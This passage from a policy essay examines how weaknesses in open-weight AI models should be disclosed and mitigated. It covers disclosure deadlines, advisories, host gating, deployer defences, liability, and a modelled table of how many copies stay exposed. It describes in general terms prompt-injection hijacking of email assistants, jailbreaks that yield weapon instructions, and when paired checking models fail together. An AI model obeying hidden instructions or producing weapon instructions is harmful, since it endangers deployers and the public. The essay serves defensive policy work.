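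Those vendors generally knew how to write a patch and needed a reason to hurry. Public pressure would probably achieve less with a model that stays exploitable after retraining, because nobody knows how to fix it. Pressure could still help where a company has an option it hasn't used. Anthropic produced a new filter for Fable 5 in under three weeks once the model was offline.

Disclosure also helps people who can protect themselves without a patch. A bank that learns its email assistant is easy to hijack can immediately stop it from making payments. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) includes such workarounds in a mathematical model in which a vendor chooses when to release a patch and a public body chooses how long to keep the vulnerability secret. The vendor typically releases the patch later than is best for society, so the public body shortens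 the secret period to speed up the release. If some users have workarounds, the public body can shorten the period further. But this may increase the total harm, because attackers learn of the vulnerability while other users still have no protection.

The unprotected users of an open-weight model might include a small charity with no engineer. That is a reason to publish, along with news of the weakness, instructions the charity can follow, such as disconnecting the model from its mailbox. It doesn't justify keeping a bank that uses the same model uninformed for years.

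Someone who finds a weakness should consider who could act on the information. Deployers can do a lot about hijacking, so they need to know which models are vulnerable and under what conditions. They can do much less about a jailbreak that extracts weapon instructions, since the attacker may be running a private copy and the victims may have nothing to do with the model. For such a jailbreak, the developer, its competitors and governments need the method, and the public needs to know only that the safeguards fail.

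### Deadlines when no repair is coming

CERT/CC has had its 45-day rule since 2000. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, long gave vendors 90 days to produce a patch and users another 30 to install it. Under a change made on 13 November 2026, the team publishes details 90 days after reporting a vulnerability, whether or not the vendor has fixed it (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Under the old rule, Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, details of a vulnerability patched on day 83 came out on day 113, whereas they now come out on day 90.

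Three days later Anthropic shortened its own disclosure deadline for vulnerabilities it finds in other organisations' software. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) replaces the 90-day deadline with 30 days for serious vulnerabilities and 45 for the rest. The new deadlines apply to reports made from January 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. If a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic will aim to bring in a coordinator.

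Both organisations give AI as the reason. Language models make it more likely that an attacker will find the same bug independently, and Silvanovich adds that attackers can now use a patch to work out almost at once how to exploit the bug it repairs. Secrecy therefore now protects users for less time. Some security researchers doubt that maintainers can keep up. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports that 100,000 vulnerabilities had already been discovered in 2026, more than double the total for 2025. It quotes the researcher Marcus Hutchins, who warns that maintainers will "burn out and give up".

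On an open-source security mailing list, the maintainer Jeremy Stanley was tempted to abandon embargoes for any bug found with a language model's help, assuming that others could easily find it too. Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that this depends on how much the search costs. A bug that a small model finds on a home computer is easier to rediscover than one that takes tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing to find. The same is true of weaknesses in models. The ring attack on KataGo took thousands of GPU-days to find, so it might have stayed secret for a while, but if one person finds a jailbreak by typing into a chat window, someone else could find it the next day.

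Anthropic's shorter disclosure deadlines do not generally apply to flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic. Participants in its biological bounty need permission to disclose a jailbreak, even after Anthropic has fixed it. The danger of weapon instructions justifies some of this difference. But if Anthropic no longer expects a software bug to stay private for 90 days, it has little reason to expect a jailbreak to stay private indefinitely.

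When no repair is coming, a disclosure deadline cannot make the developer produce one sooner, and publishing a working exploit immediately makes every copy of the model easier to attack. Vendors warned Project Zero of a related problem, that companies unable to meet a deadline may stop trying. Project Zero has made rare exceptions to its deadlines, including one for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors. Chipmakers learned of the flaws in June 2017 and the public in January 2018. Operating system makers used those months to prepare workarounds, some of which slowed computers down. The embargo was useful because it gave them time to do this. An equally long embargo on a model's weakness would achieve little if nobody was preparing a defense.

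Finders and developers could keep the deadline but publish a warning instead of the exploit. On day 45, for example, a coordinator could announce which models are affected, what an attacker can make them do, and which permissions deployers should remove. The coordinator would withhold the method and check every few months whether attackers had found it.

Under Project Zero's new rule, the publication date no longer depends on whether the team and the vendor agree that a bug is fixed. That would suit this arrangement, because such agreement was often hard to reach for ordinary software and would be harder still for a retrained model.

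A developer's behaviour can also justify publishing before the deadline. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* allows this when a vendor fails to respond, acts in bad faith or denies that the vulnerability exists. By that standard, Barton-Cooper was entitled to go public after xAI did not respond, though he was right to leave out the method because the jailbreak produces weapon instructions.

### Publishing only part of a finding

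Security organisations have long published vulnerabilities while keeping some details private. When CERT/CC introduced its 45-day rule, it continued to withhold exploits, according to Government Technology.

Project Zero began a different kind of partial disclosure in July 2025. Within a week of reporting a vulnerability, the team now publishes the name of the vendor or open-source project, the affected product, the date of the report and the date when the deadline expires (Schneier on Security, *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, 2025). Willis (2025) explains that a supplier may have a fix ready long before the companies that build on its software pass the fix on to their users. An early notice gives those companies a reason to ask the supplier what is coming.

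Companies that build on open-weight models could use such notices too. A notice would alert Cursor, which made Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, to a reported serious weakness in K2.5 without revealing to attackers how to trigger it. CERT/CC also shares full details before publication with trusted organisations that can help with a solution. These organisations may include vendors whose products aren't vulnerable and critical infrastructure operators it believes are at risk. For a model, the equivalent group would be the main hosting companies and perhaps a few large deployers.

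How much someone who finds an exploit can safely reveal depends on the exploit. A strong Go player who hears that KataGo misjudges rings of stones already knows most of the attack, whereas CAISI's figures on how often a jailbreak worked on DeepSeek's models revealed almost nothing about the technique. But vague warnings are hard to check, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed. The finder can help by giving the method to one or two independent testers, who then say publicly whether it worked.

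### Advisories and CVE numbers

A public advisory is the quickest measure. CERT/CC, CISA or CAISI can publish one about any model without the developer's consent. An advisory doesn't compel anyone to act, and it helps only deployers who read it and know which model they are running. In April 2025, CERT/CC published a note about two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' chatbots, describing both techniques in general terms. CERT/CC also posts vendors' statements with its notes, including those that dispute its assessment.

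A CVE number would make an advisory easier to use, because many companies already have software that checks the programs they run against the CVE list. Whether a weakness in a model qualifies for a number is unsettled. CERT/CC intends every "eligible" vulnerability it coordinates to get one, but its policy doesn't mention models. If the vendor can assign CVE numbers itself, CERT/CC prefers to let it do so, and steps in if the vendor declines. So a developer couldn't block a number by refusing to issue it, but it could argue that the weakness wasn't eligible.

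Weaknesses in finished products are the most likely to qualify for a CVE number. In 2025 Microsoft assigned one to EchoLeak, a flaw in its Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract a company's private data by sending it an email. The flaw breached confidentiality in a product that Microsoft ran and could repair. An open-weight model that obeys hidden instructions doesn't leak anything until someone connects it to private data, so each product built on the model might need its own number. A jailbreak that produces weapon instructions probably wouldn't qualify under the CVE programme's present definition.

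A company's scanning software would also have to recognise the model. It could compare the weights file with a list of fingerprints, but any fine-tuning changes the fingerprint, and the company may not know the original model's name. A useful entry would identify the whole model family and include a harmless test that deployers could run on their own version.

An advisory requires little except expert time, which is already scarce. Saini notes in *Security and Vendor response* that GitHub, the main site for sharing code, made more than 6,000 advisory decisions a month in spring 2026 and still received more reports and requests than it could review.

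### What hosts can do

Hugging Face can put a warning beside a model's files, require people to identify themselves before downloading (known as gating), or remove the files. Because it runs the site, it can do this without waiting for a court or regulator. But these measures can affect only future downloads from that site.

In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, but somebody posted the weights publicly about a week later. In 2022, Hugging Face removed GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from an abusive internet forum, but people had already downloaded it more than a thousand times. Neither company was responding to an exploitable weakness, but copies of an exploitable model would spread in the same way. Licences are also hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models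 for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

Gating has one benefit that survives a leak, which is that the developer has a list of people to warn. If downloaders have to give a working email address, the developer can write to them when somebody finds a weakness. Most hospitals and software companies will give real addresses, even though criminals won't.

Warnings and gating do little harm, though gating takes away some users' privacy. Removal can do more harm, because it also takes the files from researchers who are studying the weakness and from deployers who want to test a defence. A host that removes a model should still give these people access.

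### What deployers can do without a repair

A deployer can protect its own copy without anyone's permission. It can screen incoming text for hidden instructions, although a filter will miss some attacks and block some harmless messages. It can also require a person to approve risky actions. If an assistant proposes 200 payments a day and each check takes a minute, a clerk will need over three hours a day to check them all. The clerk may also start approving payments without reading them. Even an attentive person can make mistakes, as when Waymo's remote assistant wrongly told a car that a school bus's signals were off.

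A second, different model can check the first one's decisions, but this helps only if the two models tend to fail on different inputs. Suppose each misses 10 per cent of attacks. If their failures are independent, 1 per cent of attacks will get past both. If half the attacks that fool the first model also fool the second, 5 per cent will.

In experiments with Go, the adversary that almost always beat KataGo rarely beat Leela Zero, which gives some hope that two different models will not always fail together. But people who understood the attack could adapt it to beat both. Jailbreaks also often work on several companies' models, so a deployer who pairs two models should test them together before relying on them.

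Taking away the model's permissions is cruder than any of these defences but more reliable. A hijacked assistant can't send money if it has no access to the bank account, even if nobody foresaw the attack. The drawback is that the assistant can do less.

De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, gives a similar reason for regulating applications as well as models. He considers rules that require AI-generated content to carry a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies its origin. People who have a model's weights can often remove the watermarking mechanism, so he would apply this requirement to the finished application. Protection against hijacking also depends heavily on the application, particularly on what it lets the model read and do.

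### Bans and purchasing rules

A government can forbid its agencies and contractors to use a model. Such a ban reaches copies that the developer can't change, because it applies to the agencies and contractors running them. The American order against DeepSeek works this way. But an agency that has to replace DeepSeek quickly could choose a model that is just as easy to hijack.

A purchasing rule based on a test would be fairer than a list of banned names, and probably safer. An agency might connect a model to its email only if testers who had developed attacks against that system succeeded in fewer than 1 per cent of their attempts. If no product passed, the agency could still use a model for work that gave the model no access to private data. The rule would treat American and Chinese models alike and give suppliers a reason to improve their products. It would cost more than a list, though,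 because someone would have to repeat the test after every important change to the system.

Governments could extend such rules to hospitals, power companies and other high-stakes users through the regulators that already supervise them. The rules wouldn't cover an ordinary business, let alone a private individual with a downloaded copy.

### Paying for a repair

A developer may lack the money or interest to repair an old model. The model's users could pay instead. Software companies started several large schemes of this kind in 2026, three of which Saini describes. OpenAI's Patch the Planet funds researchers to turn bug reports into finished fixes, and more than 30 open-source projects have joined. IBM and Red Hat have committed $5 billion to Lightwell, a subscription service that adapts fixes to the older versions of software that its customers still run. The security company Chainguard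 runs Athena, whose member companies pool the vulnerabilities they find and receive repaired software before those vulnerabilities become public.

All three repair ordinary software, but Lightwell's approach would suit models well. A hospital that has built its systems around an old version needs a safer copy of that version more than a better model it cannot install. The work would be less predictable than repairing code, and a fund would also have to pay for the search for new attacks, which for KataGo cost far more than the retraining.

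Saini is mainly concerned that these schemes repair shared software first for the organisations that can pay. No company publishes how long everyone else waits for a fix, or what share of the vulnerabilities are fixed in the public version. A public fund for repairing open-weight models could require that the repaired weights be released to everyone at the same time.

### Before the next version

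OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It published the smallest version in February and the largest in November, and watched for misuse in between. Two graduate students released their own version of the largest model in August, which shows that a developer gains little by waiting if others can build the same model.

A developer can run a new model on its own servers before publishing the weights. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3 and planned to publish the weights 11 days after putting the model online. That was long enough for CAISI and UK AISI to publish test results but hardly long enough to retrain the model. Three months would give outsiders time to search for jailbreaks and the developer time to train against the best ones. The developer should also try every known exploit on the new version, since a jailbreak for DeepSeek V3.2 worked unchanged on V4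 Pro. It should also pay someone to look for new exploits.

Özcan and colleagues propose that how freely developers release a model's weights should depend on how safe they can show the model to be. They suggest using safety cases, which UK AISI has helped develop. In a safety case, a developer makes precise claims about what the system will not do and gives the evidence and reasoning for each. A safety case would be more informative than a list of test scores because a reviewer could see which claim a new jailbreak disproves.

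De Gregorio would restrict particular abilities instead of whole models. A developer might publish the core weights but release the parts related to hacking only to people who have proved their identity. He admits this is technically difficult, and Moonshot had limited success when it tried to filter hacking material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data.

Most of these measures are voluntary, and a developer that adopts them loses time to competitors that don't. Governments could remove much of this disadvantage by requiring every developer to run the same tests, but testing the next version or releasing it in stages will not change the copies already in circulation.

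### Liability for continued use

People harmed by a model can sue a deployer that kept using it after a warning. Courts can award damages, which gives deployers a reason to heed warnings. Companies have already paid for similar failures with ordinary software. In 2017 the American credit bureau Equifax failed to patch a known vulnerability in Apache Struts, and attackers stole personal data on about 147 million people. Equifax later agreed to pay at least $575 million in a settlement.

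Equifax could have installed a patch, but a deployer whose model has no patch would have to show that it took other reasonable steps, such as removing permissions or adding human checks. Liability would reach only deployers that victims can identify and that have money to pay. It might also lead small organisations to give up useful models, so a court should consider whether the advisory contained instructions that such organisations could follow.

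De Gregorio objects to broad liability for open-weight developers because they can neither see nor control what people do with their models. He also thinks such liability would favour closed models. The objection about control is much weaker for a deployer, which chose where to use the model and can switch it off.

### How many copies would remain exposed

Suppose 10,000 copies of an open-weight model are in use, attackers can hijack the model by hiding instructions in emails, and its refusals are easy to remove. The numbers in this example are invented.

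Honest organisations run 9,000 of the copies. Hosting companies run 3,000 of these for their customers, government agencies run 1,000 on their own machines, and other organisations run 5,000 on theirs. Criminals hold the other 1,000 copies on private computers and want dangerous answers from them.

The measures work as follows:

- An advisory persuades 20 per cent of the honest organisations to take away the permissions that make hijacking dangerous. If they are also liable for continued use, 60 per cent do so.
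- The hosting companies all add a filter, which protects 90 per cent of their customers' copies.
- A government ban makes every agency stop using the model.
- A developer publishes partly repaired weights. All the hosting companies install them, but only 25 per cent of the organisations with their own machines do. The repair protects 80 per cent of the copies that receive it.

| Measure | Honest copies still exposed | Criminals' copies still usable | Total |
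|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Host removes the files from its site | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Liability, but no advisory | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Government ban | 8,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Advisory | 7,200 | 1,000 | 8,200 |
| Filter at the hosting companies | 6,300 | 1,000 | 7,300 |
| Partly repaired weights | 5,400 | 1,000 | 6,400 |
| Advisory and filter | 5,040 | 1,000 | 6,040 |
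| Advisory and liability | 3,600 | 1,000 | 4,600 |
| All of them | 1,624 | 1,000 | 2,624 |

Removing the files might prevent new copies but doesn't affect existing ones. Liability alone has no effect here because the organisations don't know about the weakness, but it triples the effect of an advisory.

With every measure in place, the ban removes all 1,000 government copies. Of the 3,000 copies at hosting companies, 1,200 belong to customers who ignored the advisory. The filter protects all but 120 of these, and the repair leaves 24 of those 120 exposed. Of the 5,000 other copies, 2,000 belong to organisations that ignored the advisory. Installing the new weights on a quarter of these 2,000 copies protects 400 and leaves 1,600 exposed.

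This calculation assumes that an organisation that ignores the advisory is as likely as any other to install new weights, but the same organisations may well neglect both. If none of those that ignored the advisory installed the new weights on their own machines, 2,000 of their copies would remain exposed instead of 1,600.

The criminals' column is the same for every measure, because each one depends on an honest host, deployer or agency. De Gregorio lists other measures that fail once criminals have the weights, including monitoring, access controls, and limits on how many requests a user can send.

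A developer can do more to hinder criminals before releasing a model's weights, by delaying the release or leaving dangerous material out of the training data. After release, defenders have to protect the criminals' targets. For example, a hospital can patch software that criminals would use the model to attack, and a company that makes DNA to order can refuse to supply the sequence of a dangerous virus.
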